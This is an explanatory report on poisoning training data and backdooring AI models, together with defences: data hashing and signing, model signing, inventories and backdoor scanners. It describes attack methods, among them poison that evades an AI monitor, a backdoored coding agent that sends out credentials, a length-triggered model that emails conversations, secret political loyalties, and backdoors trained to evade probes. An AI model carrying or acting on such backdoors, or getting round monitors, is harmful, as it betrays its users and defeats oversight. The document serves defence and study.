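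Larger models generally learned the harmful answers and the slant faster. They also tended to learn the code backdoor faster, but that trend was not statistically significant. In one family, Google's Gemma 2, the larger versions seemed less susceptible than the smaller ones. Without Gemma 2, the code backdoor trend becomes significant in every round of training except the first. But the researchers excluded that family after seeing its results, so this adds only a little evidence that larger models are more susceptible.

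The two studies are fairly consistent. If a larger model learns more from each example, that could offset the extra clean text it reads, which would explain why the number of documents needed stayed about the same. Banerjee and Aarne go further, citing both studies as evidence that larger models are more vulnerable and that a small number of documents may be able to poison a model of any size. Souly and colleagues found a roughly constant requirement in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and how far beyond that it holds is still a guess. Larger datasets do help an attacker, because they offer more places to hide the same 250 documents.

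### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor much stronger. In most earlier studies, adding clean data weakened the backdoor or made little difference.

Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs are unrelated to it. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users by a copy without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72% of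 the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. In Gemma-3-4b, another small model, adding the other users' lists raised the rate from 0% to 98.7%.

More training doesn't explain the change. Training Qwen3-8B on the poisoned lists for the same number of steps produced no German, and training it on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced at most 4% German.

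Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can't learn from it which of them goes with German. It mostly attaches the trait to the task, the more prominent feature. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve continuing lists of numbers, so the trait never shows there. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

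They express this as a simple regression model, in which L is the fraction of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The similarity q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison except for the trigger and the trait. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. If the added clean data is unrelated, L stays at 3%.

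The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match with the measured 72% does not test the theory. But the equation predicts the general pattern. General instruction data had no such effect in the German experiment, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples however much clean data there was. The equation also can't explain why Gemma-3-4b learned the trait without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

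The effect also appeared without subliminal learning. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the stated test instead of doing the task properly, under an instruction that openly asked for this. Developers sometimes add such instructions on purpose, hoping that the model will behave badly only when told to. After training on the poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers (ones reflecting harmful aims its developers didn't intend) to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before this training. When clean examples made up 80% of the training set, the rate reached 15.7% under that instruction but stayed at 4.5% under a normal one. A simple classifier of handwritten digits showed the same effect, so it isn't limited to language models.

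Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and data they had built for the purpose. They tested fine-tuning but not pre-training, and in nearly all the language experiments they trained a small add-on rather than the whole model. Their results don't conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who always mixed poison with clean data and so never tested the poison by itself. The lesson for developers is that a supplier's batch may look safe when someone trains a test model on it, but still plant a backdoor once it is mixed with similar data from elsewhere.

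### Harmful data that looks harmless

Developers also screen training data by having another model read it and flag anything dangerous. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this defence at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They asked a Claude model to write fine-tuning examples that would make a small research model misaligned and also get past a monitor like those Anthropic runs on its real training data. Claude could test its examples against the monitor and revise them, and with enough attempts it succeeded at both.

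The researchers deliberately tilted the contest in the attacker's favour. An outside attacker would not normally have a copy of the monitor to practise on, and Anthropic has other defences. Still, the result adds to the case for keeping filtering rules secret. In a fictional scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese operatives break into an AI company, learn how its data filters work, and fill public code repositories with material that gets past them. The experiment suggests that an AI model could do much of this writing.

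The data in that experiment came from a long search, but a screen can also miss harmful training data that nobody wrote to evade it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports experiments that taught models seven false facts in two ways, only one of which made the models misaligned. Two AI classifiers read 400 examples from each dataset. They flagged at most 2.25% of any false-fact dataset and could not distinguish the misaligning version from the other. On openly harmful text, the same classifiers flagged 76% and 96% of a set of bad medical advice and at least 97% of a set of risky financial advice.

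Both studies show that screening texts for what they say can miss poison, because the damage depends on what a model learns from them. Screening is still worthwhile against crude poison, including most of what a careless or unskilled attacker would produce.

### Reports from outside the laboratory

There is much less evidence of real attacks than of experimental ones. The best-known claim concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025. Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek then trained on it, and that users could get around the model's safeguards as a result. They present this as proof that such attacks are already happening.

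Their only source for it is an article co-written by Pliny, who says he planted the text. He may well be right, since posting text in a public repository is easy and developers train on public code. But a successful bypass doesn't show that the planted text caused it, because people also get around models' safeguards with prompts that nobody planted in the training data. Better evidence would be a copy of the text in DeepSeek's training data, together with a comparison model that was trained without it and resisted the same prompts. Until someone produces such evidence, his claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

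Propaganda is a form of poisoning that needs no trigger. A government can publish the same stories on many websites and wait for crawlers to collect them. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian sites, is the best-known suspected example. The publishing is easy to document because anyone can visit the sites, but it is much harder to show that the stories changed a model through its training. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so one that repeats a false story may have just retrieved it from a search. To tell the difference, a tester would have to turn off search and ask again, and ideally compare models from before and after the stories appeared.

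Bowen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that slanted text can bias a model. They mixed a small number of hostile answers about Joe Biden into a set of book excerpts and fine-tuned several OpenAI models on the mixture. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then showed nearly the highest possible bias scores on new questions about him. But the dataset contained no other views of Biden, whereas a model trained on the whole web learns from many competing accounts of any prominent politician. A propaganda campaign would probably have more influence on obscure subjects, where its own pages make up most of the available text.

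## How training data is protected

*AI Data Security*, a May 2025 information sheet from the NSA (2025) and five partner agencies, contains much of the official advice on protecting training data. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Some of the advice is easy for a power company to follow but almost impossible for a company training a frontier model.

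The agencies recommend ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources and record where data came from.
2. Use hashes to check that nobody has altered data in storage or transit.
3. Sign the original data and every revision.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Keep it on certified storage devices.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as masking personal details.
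9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

Practices 5 to 9 mostly keep data confidential, although access controls also make it harder for insiders to tamper with data. Someone who poisons a public web page doesn't have to get past any of these practices. Protection against poisoning depends mainly on the first four practices and on filtering, which the agencies cover separately.

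### Choosing sources

The agencies advise data buyers to consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. This is a weak promise because a supplier that never looked for compromised data could truthfully make it. The agencies also say that suppliers should ideally describe their filtering methods and provide test results, which would be more useful because buyers can examine the results.

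Creators can attach content credentials to images and other media. These are cryptographically protected records of who made a file and how it was edited. They help establish the file's origin but can't show that its content is true.

For data from the web, the advice depends on how the dataset came together.

| Kind of dataset | What maintainers should do | What developers should do | Remaining weakness |
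|---|---|---|---|
| Curated list of addresses, such as COYO-700M | Publish a hash of every item, download items again periodically, and remove or flag any that have changed | Check every hash at download and discard mismatches | An item may already have been bad when the maintainers hashed it |
| Collected snapshot, such as Wikipedia | Copy pages in random order, or freeze edits until reviewers have seen them | Use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified | Reviewers can miss subtle edits |
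| Open crawl of the web | No trusted maintainer exists | Trust an item only if it appears on many sites | An attacker may control many sites |

The subtle edits that worry the agencies include hidden watermarks, which look harmless to a human reviewer but affect what a model learns.

The advice on open crawls is the hardest to follow. The agencies recommend that organisations without the resources to check crawled data avoid it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. A power company can avoid crawled data, but a developer of large language models depends on it. Counting the sites that carry a story is a poor test for propaganda, because a network like Pravda, which publishes the same stories on many sites, would pass.

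### Hashing at collection and checking at download

Suppose a maintainer publishes a list of one million images with a hash for each. A year later, someone buys an expired domain and replaces one image hosted there. A developer's download tool computes the hash of every file it receives and compares it with the published one. It finds one mismatch and discards the altered file, however small the change.

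A 384-bit hash is 48 bytes long, so hashes for the five billion images in LAION-5B would take up about 240 gigabytes, compared with several hundred terabytes for the images.

The main drawback is that hashes also change for harmless reasons. If a website compresses its pictures again to save space, they will all fail the check, and the developer will lose good data. These losses grow as a list ages, so the agencies want maintainers to periodically download the items again and inspect any that have changed.

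Suppose an attacker publishes a poisoned web page, a crawler collects it, and the developer hashes and signs the batch. When the developer recomputes the hash before training six months later, every check passes because the copy hasn't changed since the developer received it. Hashes stopped the attack on the image list because the maintainer had recorded the original picture's hash before anyone replaced the picture. The poisoned page never had a clean version to compare with, and the agencies acknowledge that this is a general problem with crawled data.

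### Signed revisions and an append-only record

Developers usually change data before training on it, for example by cropping images, stripping formatting from web pages or correcting labels, and each change produces a new hash. The agencies therefore want developers to store every lasting change as a new entry, with a description of the change and the signature of the person who made it.

These entries go into an append-only record, which people can add to but can't quietly delete from. A common way to build one is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry and forge the signatures of everyone who made those entries. The agencies want to prevent any single person or organisation from manipulating the data undetected.

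An insider with a valid key can still add poisoned examples, and the record will show them as properly signed. But once someone discovers the poison, investigators can see who signed it and check everything else that person added. Similarly, when the developer learns about the poisoned web page, it can use the record to look up which training runs used the page and what else came from the same site.

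An append-only record conflicts with the need to delete data, and the agencies accept that developers may have to remove old material. One solution is to delete the content but keep its hash and a signed note of the deletion.

### Filtering

Hashes, signatures and records protect data that a developer has already accepted. Developers use filters to decide what to accept, and the agencies offer much less guidance on these. They recommend anomaly detection, in which software looks for statistically unusual examples, and cleaning the data before every training or fine-tuning run. But they concede that it is currently impractical to prescribe precise methods for filtering the data behind large general-purpose models, and they call the work "a best-effort endeavor".

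Filtering out poisoned documents is hard, but even an imperfect filter is worth having. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and its filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents but also wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The filter will flag about ten million documents, including 225 poisoned ones. Nobody can read that many, so the developer discards them all. That leaves 25 poisoned documents, and the attack by Souly and colleagues failed with 100.

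The attacker can still get 250 pages through the filter by publishing 2,500, but this is ten times as much work, and 2,500 similar pages are easier to notice. The agencies recommend removing near-duplicates, mainly because repetition makes models less accurate, but this would also catch an attacker who publishes many versions of the same page.

A 90% detection rate is optimistic for subtle poison. In *Knowingly Wrong*, AI classifiers detected at most 2.25% of the false facts. At that rate, about 244 of the 250 documents would get through.

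The agencies also suggest using the consensus of several models, since poisoned data may affect only some of them. This works if the models were trained on different data, but models trained on the same web crawl could all have the same backdoor. Training several frontier models would also multiply an already enormous cost.

### Isolation and aborted runs

An insider or intruder could still alter data between the last check and the start of training. To prevent this, the agencies recommend processing data in secure enclaves, which are isolated computing environments. They also recommend a Zero Trust network, which verifies every request, even one from a machine inside the organisation.

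When a training run opens the database, the software should verify the database's certificate, a digital credential that shows whether the database is authentic. If the check fails, the agencies advise aborting the training and auditing the entire database.

Before training starts, following this rule wastes little more than some time on expensive chips. Two months into a run, it would waste far more, though a developer could return to the last checkpoint saved before the suspect data entered. A check can also fail without an attack, for example because someone forgot to renew a certificate. Engineers will therefore be tempted to override the rule, so a developer should decide in advance who may do so.

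### Outnumbering the poison

The agencies also suggest that developers dilute poisoned data by adding clean data. They write that if a developer adds enough, the model may "forget" the poisoned examples, as long as there are only a few.

Experiments that Souly and colleagues published later in 2025 weaken the case for this advice, because the number of poisoned documents an attack needed barely changed as the amount of clean data grew. Their pre-training runs don't fully isolate the effect of dilution, since the models with the most clean data were also the largest, but their fine-tuning tests gave similar results. Clarke and colleagues found cases in which adding clean data made the backdoor stronger.

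The agencies suggest augmentation as one way to get more data. It means creating slight variations of existing examples. But if the existing data contains unnoticed poisoned examples, augmentation will copy those too. Making four variations of each of 250 poisoned documents would bring the total to 1,250, assuming the variations keep the trigger. This could make the attack more effective.

Clean data may be more useful at the end of training. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, clean data used at that stage gradually weakened a backdoor. This is a reason to train on the most trustworthy data last, but it doesn't mean that a large dataset is safe because of its size.

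### Abrupt changes and dormant backdoors

The agencies recommend monitoring a running system's inputs and outputs, partly to detect data drift, in which the system becomes less accurate because the data it receives no longer resembles its training data. They say that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack.

Monitoring a model's average performance would not reveal a dormant backdoor. The backdoor was there from the first day, so the operator has no record of how the model performed without it. Even if one request in a million contains the trigger and the model answers every such request wrongly, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.0001 percentage points.

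The rule can also make drift look like poisoning. One of the agencies' examples of drift is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change the inputs overnight. An attacker could also disguise poisoning as drift by slowly adding bad examples through user feedback. The rule works best for systems with steady, predictable inputs, such as a fraud detector, and against attackers who want quick results.

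### Signatures and advances in code-breaking

A developer may need the signatures on its datasets to remain trustworthy for many years. In 2035, for example, an auditor might want to know what data a company used to train a model in 2026. If someone has learned to forge the company's signatures by then, they could produce an altered dataset with an apparently valid signature from 2026, and the signatures alone would no longer show which version was genuine. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* describes the same danger for digital passports, where forged documents could pass every cryptographic check.

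Conventional signature schemes such as RSA rely on mathematical problems that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve. The May 2025 sheet therefore recommends quantum-resistant signatures and refers to two NIST standards. One, ML-DSA, is based on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, and the other is based on hash functions.

AI became a reason to worry about these schemes in late 2026. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers of lattice research by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum algorithm for attacking the mathematics behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM, a related standard that helps two parties agree on a secret key. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Anthropic had already disclosed an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, in July.

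The November attack is not practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are still impractical.

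The result matters because making the components of these lattice schemes larger adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. Each scheme has *k* components of size *n*, and if *k* stays the same, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* to the power of log *n*. ML-DSA doesn't rely on larger components for its higher security levels. It keeps *n* at 256 and adds more components. But CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon and doesn't know whether the improvements will reach the sizes in use. Anthropic described itself as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

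On December 2, the NSA urged everyone who owns, operates or supplies US national security systems to move to quantum-resistant cryptography faster. The same day, it issued a joint statement with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies said that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

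The agencies have not made the details public. The NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms, and didn't say whether the private disclosures went beyond published work (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The phrase "now in use" might suggest a more serious discovery than Anthropic's, but it could also refer to the published result, since some organisations have already begun using the new lattice standards.

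Statements from the companies and NIST do not settle the matter. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle signed OpenAI's two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, which supports the government's guidance and promises help with the transition but mentions no discoveries. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards after assessing the results "reported by Anthropic". That statement doesn't cover any discoveries that companies have disclosed only in private. Biometric Update reports that NIST plans to retire older algorithms sooner but has given no new dates.

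Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that much of the alarm was premature, because weakening a mathematical assumption is not the same as breaking a scheme built on it. This is a fair reading of the published research, but nobody outside the companies and agencies can say whether it also holds for the private disclosures.

Existing deadlines mostly concern government systems. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Other federal agencies have until the end of 2031 to switch their most important systems to quantum-resistant signatures, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. A private developer that signs its own training data has more freedom over when to switch, but waiting makes little sense when its records may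 have to last a decade.

The developer also doesn't have to rely on a single scheme. CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that people can replace any scheme quickly. Stern's (2026) slides on the algorithms approved for US national security systems list the strongest version of ML-DSA for general use and two hash-based schemes for signing software. A developer could sign a dataset with both ML-DSA and a hash-based scheme, so that a forger would have to break both. Hash-based signatures tend to be larger, but this hardly matters when one signature can cover the list of hashes for an entire dataset. If one scheme later looks weak, the developer can re-sign old records with a new one, as long as it does so before anyone can forge them.

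## Tampered models and how they are detected

Signed records of training data mainly help the company that trains the model. Most organisations that use open-weight models never see that data. A hospital or ministry downloads the finished files, often from someone who has modified the original developer's release, and has to decide whether to trust those files.

A model file can be harmful in three ways. First, it may contain code that attacks the computer that opens it. Developers have often distributed models as Pickle files, which can contain instructions that run as soon as the file is loaded. Attackers have hidden malicious programs in model files, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Second, someone may have altered the weights after the developer finished training. Third, the model may have learned a backdoor during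 training from poisoned data that the developer didn't notice. Ordinary security software can look for hostile code, but altered weights and learned backdoors are harder to find because they are only numbers among the billions in the file.

### From sabotage to secret loyalties

How hard tampering is to detect depends partly on the attacker's goal. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two kinds of tampering and consider one of them, sabotage, fairly easy to detect. If someone adds random noise to the weights, for example, the model's error rate jumps, and developers routinely record that rate at every checkpoint.

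Subversion can be much harder to detect. A broad political slant is easier to detect than other forms, although people will disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a backdoored military drone that passes every test but refuses to engage any target displaying a certain visual marker. Researchers have built both slanted and backdoored language models many times.

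Secret loyalties, which need no trigger, were only a forecast when Banerjee and Aarne wrote about them. They think a secret loyalty differs from a backdoor mostly in how capable the model is, so poisoned data that gives a current model a simple bias might give a more capable one a hidden agenda.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses a broader definition that covers any model someone has intentionally made to advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing it. It ranks these models by how wide a range of situations activates the loyalty and how much discretion the model has in acting on it. A model that always gives the same output after a fixed phrase ranks lowest on both.

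In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 favour one politician. In test conversations where the user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, each model encouraged the user to act about 70% of the time. The models did so in at most 2.5% of conversations when the user didn't hold such views, and in at most 1% when a different politician was involved.

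The researchers used about 60,000 example conversations to train the loyalty into a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas the same model learned a simple backdoor, responding to a fixed phrase, from fewer than 1,000. Needing so much more data makes a loyalty harder to plant through public web pages. Nobody has yet shown a broad loyalty that works without any set conditions.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, reports that a deployed frontier model has systematically looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A bias towards one person can evidently reach the public, but under Forethought's definition it is a secret loyalty only if someone deliberately put it there and hid it.

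### Backdoors built in 2026

Many people download "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models edited so that they no longer refuse requests. To test how hard it would be to hide something else in such an edit, researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery fine-tuned a backdoor into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ran the model inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent (*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, October 2026). When the backdoor's trigger appeared, the model used the agent's tools to send the project's credentials to the researchers.

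The backdoor fired in 50 of 50 tests with the trigger, and the model chose the right action in 50 of 50 tests without it. The work cost less than $50, and training this version took about two and a half hours. In a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, 15 poisoned examples among 1,500 were enough to make the backdoor fire 75% to 98% of the time. ProjectDiscovery sells security testing, so it has an interest in alarming people, but its results are consistent with earlier poisoning experiments.

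In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) at Pillar Security and Fujitsu altered a much larger model while changing very little of it. They targeted a large table of learned values that some recent models use to store knowledge. As the model reads a text, it looks up the values for particular sequences of words, and a set of "gates" controls how strongly those values affect its answer.

They attacked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters. They left the table unchanged and modified only the 32.8 million parameters that connect it to the rest of the model, 0.019% of the total. The backdoor was meant to make the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They made two backdoored copies and tested each on a different standard set of harmful requests.

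| Share of harmful requests answered | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The backdoor worked only about half the time, much less reliably than ProjectDiscovery's. But without the trigger, the altered model was no more likely than the original to answer a harmful request. On 100 ordinary factual questions, one of the altered copies scored 84% and the original 87%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

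Fogel and colleagues built a tiny model with the same kind of memory to learn how the backdoor worked. The attack succeeded 96.6% of the time in this model, but closing the memory's gates while the model read the trigger cut the success rate to 0.32%. The backdoor therefore depended on the memory component, and checking the model's other weights would have found nothing wrong.

Microsoft researchers made an even smaller change, described in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). They altered fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining the model. In one example, a change of date made an agent download and run an attacker's code. Microsoft has not seen real attackers use the technique.

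This result weakens Banerjee and Aarne's view that direct changes to weights are easy to detect. They were thinking of crude damage, such as added noise, that makes the whole model worse. Changing ten mostly inactive neurons leaves the model's ordinary performance intact.

### Safer files, signatures and inventories

Hostile code in model files is the easiest of these problems to fix. Safetensors, a format from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, stores only arrays of numbers and a description of their layout, so loading a file does not run any code from it. Hosting sites also scan uploads, but researchers at F5 Labs warn against treating those scans as a guarantee. Some models come with separate program files, which need the same checks as any other software. A safe format does not protect against backdoors, which are in the numbers.

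Model signing helps detect changes to a model's weights. A large model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the settings and the vocabulary used to split text into tokens. The publisher computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a document called a manifest, and signs the manifest. The user verifies the signature, recomputes every hash and compares the results with the list. The user should get the publisher's public key from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who controls that page could replace the key too.

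Fogel and colleagues built a checker of this kind and tested it on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It accepted the original and rejected their altered version. They stress that the manifest has to cover every part of the model. If a developer distributes the memory table as a separate download, the manifest must also tie it to the right model, or an attacker could swap in a different table.

When someone fine-tunes, merges or compresses a model, they produce new files that no longer match the original developer's signature. They can sign the new version themselves, but the user then has to trust them. A valid signature from an anonymous uploader of abliterated models shows only that the same uploader approved the file. Signatures would be more useful if each person who modified a model also recorded the hash of the version they started from, so that users could trace the model back to its original developer.

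An AI component inventory, often called an AI bill of materials, can record this history. It lists a system's base model, datasets, later modifications and software, ideally with a hash for each. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software inventories, now have fields for models and datasets.

An inventory helps once someone else has found a backdoor, though it can't detect one itself. If researchers discover that a popular base model is compromised, a bank can search its inventory for every system built on that model. Those systems may still be unsafe even after fine-tuning on clean data. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes a backdoor that still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

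Inventories are only as useful as the information suppliers provide. Most developers of Chinese open-weight models don't disclose their training data, as the F5 researchers point out, and many Western developers don't either, so the dataset entry for many models would have to stay blank.

### Why testers can't try every trigger

When a backdoor responds to a phrase of five or more random words, there are too many possible phrases for a tester to try them all. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes tests with triggers of 5 to 20 random words. Even if the attacker chose from only 10,000 common words, there would be 10^20 possible five-word triggers and 10^80 possible 20-word triggers. Trying just the five-word triggers at a million prompts per second would take about three million years.

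But testers don't always need the exact phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative words could also set off several kinds of backdoor, and that the position of the trigger in the prompt hardly mattered. If a million phrases worked as well as the original five-word trigger, the search would take about three years instead of three million. That is still too slow, and an attacker can train a model to ignore similar phrases. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy if the model starts producing gibberish but hard if it adds a subtle flaw to code.

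A trigger can also be a property of the input rather than a phrase. The backdoor that survived retraining, built by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, responded to the input's length and took as few as 90 poisoned examples to plant. In one demonstration, once a conversation exceeded 700 tokens, the model tried to email its contents to an outsider in 75% of trials, without the user having to type anything unusual. The researchers tested three existing defences, which either missed the backdoor or caught it by accident. A tester who tried long inputs could find this backdoor quickly, but testers have no way to know which property of the input to vary.

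Some backdoors don't respond to their trigger until the user has customised the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes such an attack on image models. Before customisation, the trigger had no more effect than on a clean model (0.10% in one test), but afterwards it worked close to 99% of the time. Two well-known scanners had flagged none of the six poisoned models. Anyone who customises a model should therefore test it again afterwards.

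Secret loyalties are even harder to find by questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques on their models, including asking directly about hidden loyalties and writing the start of the model's answer for it. They made 30 attempts with each technique and detected nothing, even when the questions drew on knowledge of which kind of user activated the loyalty. When the questions named the politician, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%.

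An auditor could try combinations of possible beneficiaries and activating conditions, but this search also grows quickly. With 1,000 candidates for each and 20 test conversations per combination, it would take 20 million conversations. An auditor with good intelligence about likely attackers could shorten the list of candidates considerably.

Screening the training data worked better. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, an AI monitor gave its highest rating for concern to seven of the 100 examples it read, and five of those were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, it gave that rating to three examples, one of which was poisoned. These numbers are tiny, but a single confirmed example would justify an investigation. The developer can do this screening, but a customer who has only the finished model can't.

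### Scanning the model itself

Someone who has a model's files can inspect its internals as well as test its responses. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples.

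The scanner first gets the model to produce text it has memorised. It then feeds suspicious fragments of that text back to the model and looks for signs that a fragment is a trigger. One sign is that the model's attention goes mostly to the fragment rather than the rest of the prompt. Another is that its output suddenly becomes much less random. The scanner then ranks the likely triggers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner for unknown triggers found 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and every backdoor tested produced a fixed output. This is one of the best published results for finding unknown triggers, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models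 would have about a 1 in 18 chance of clearing all 13.

The false-alarm rate matters because most models are presumably clean. Suppose a hosting site scans 10,000 models, ten of which have backdoors. A scanner with an 88% detection rate would find about nine of them. If it also flagged 1% of the clean models, someone would have to investigate about 100 false alarms. A large company could manage that, but a 20% false-alarm rate would produce about 2,000.

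The scanner's first step can also fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would reveal traces of its backdoor when generating text freely. The trigger was a way of speaking that showed an obsession with Harry Potter, rather than a set phrase. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

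Other methods monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses that activity to estimate one property, such as whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also reports that such probes achieved an AUROC above 99% in controlled tests on backdoored models. This means that a probe would score a random case of imminent misbehaviour higher than a random ordinary case more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who knows about a probe could train the backdoor to evade it, and the probe may not work on other kinds of model.

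*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined the mechanism in more detail in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' internal activity into separate features and found some that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. These features did not always control the behaviour, so switching one off might leave the backdoor working. Switching off some other features did suppress it. The researchers' task was much easier than a buyer's because they knew the triggers from the start.

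Tampering can be detected more reliably when the original model is available for comparison. In the Microsoft study of altered neurons, advanced AI agents could spot suspicious changes in the weights when asked to look, but reliable detection required a comparison with the unmodified version. The implanted backdoor made large changes in a few places, whereas fine-tuning usually makes small changes across much of a model.

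This difference would probably not expose ProjectDiscovery's backdoor, because the company created it by fine-tuning. Comparing a model with the original also can't help if the developer's own training data was poisoned, because then both have the backdoor.

### Provenance before behaviour

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models themselves. Microsoft introduced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). The guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using signatures to confirm that they have the file the developer published before testing how it behaves. If a model has no signature, the guidance advises recording its integrity as an open risk.

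The order makes sense because a test result applies only to the copy tested. A bank might evaluate a model for months and then install a doctored copy from another site, or it might download a different version from the one an outside laboratory tested. "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves," according to the guidance, as quoted by Help Net Security.

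NVIDIA has since released a set of tools for testing how models behave. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that Model Risk Bench, launched on December 1, uses a list of risks shared by NVIDIA and Microsoft to find weaknesses in a model and measure whether fixes work. It gives buyers a common way to compare models, but a model with a dormant backdoor could still pass its tests.

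A valid signature proves only where a model came from, so a model poisoned before signing would still pass a provenance check. It would also pass if the developer had planted a backdoor deliberately, which many Western companies fear from Chinese models.

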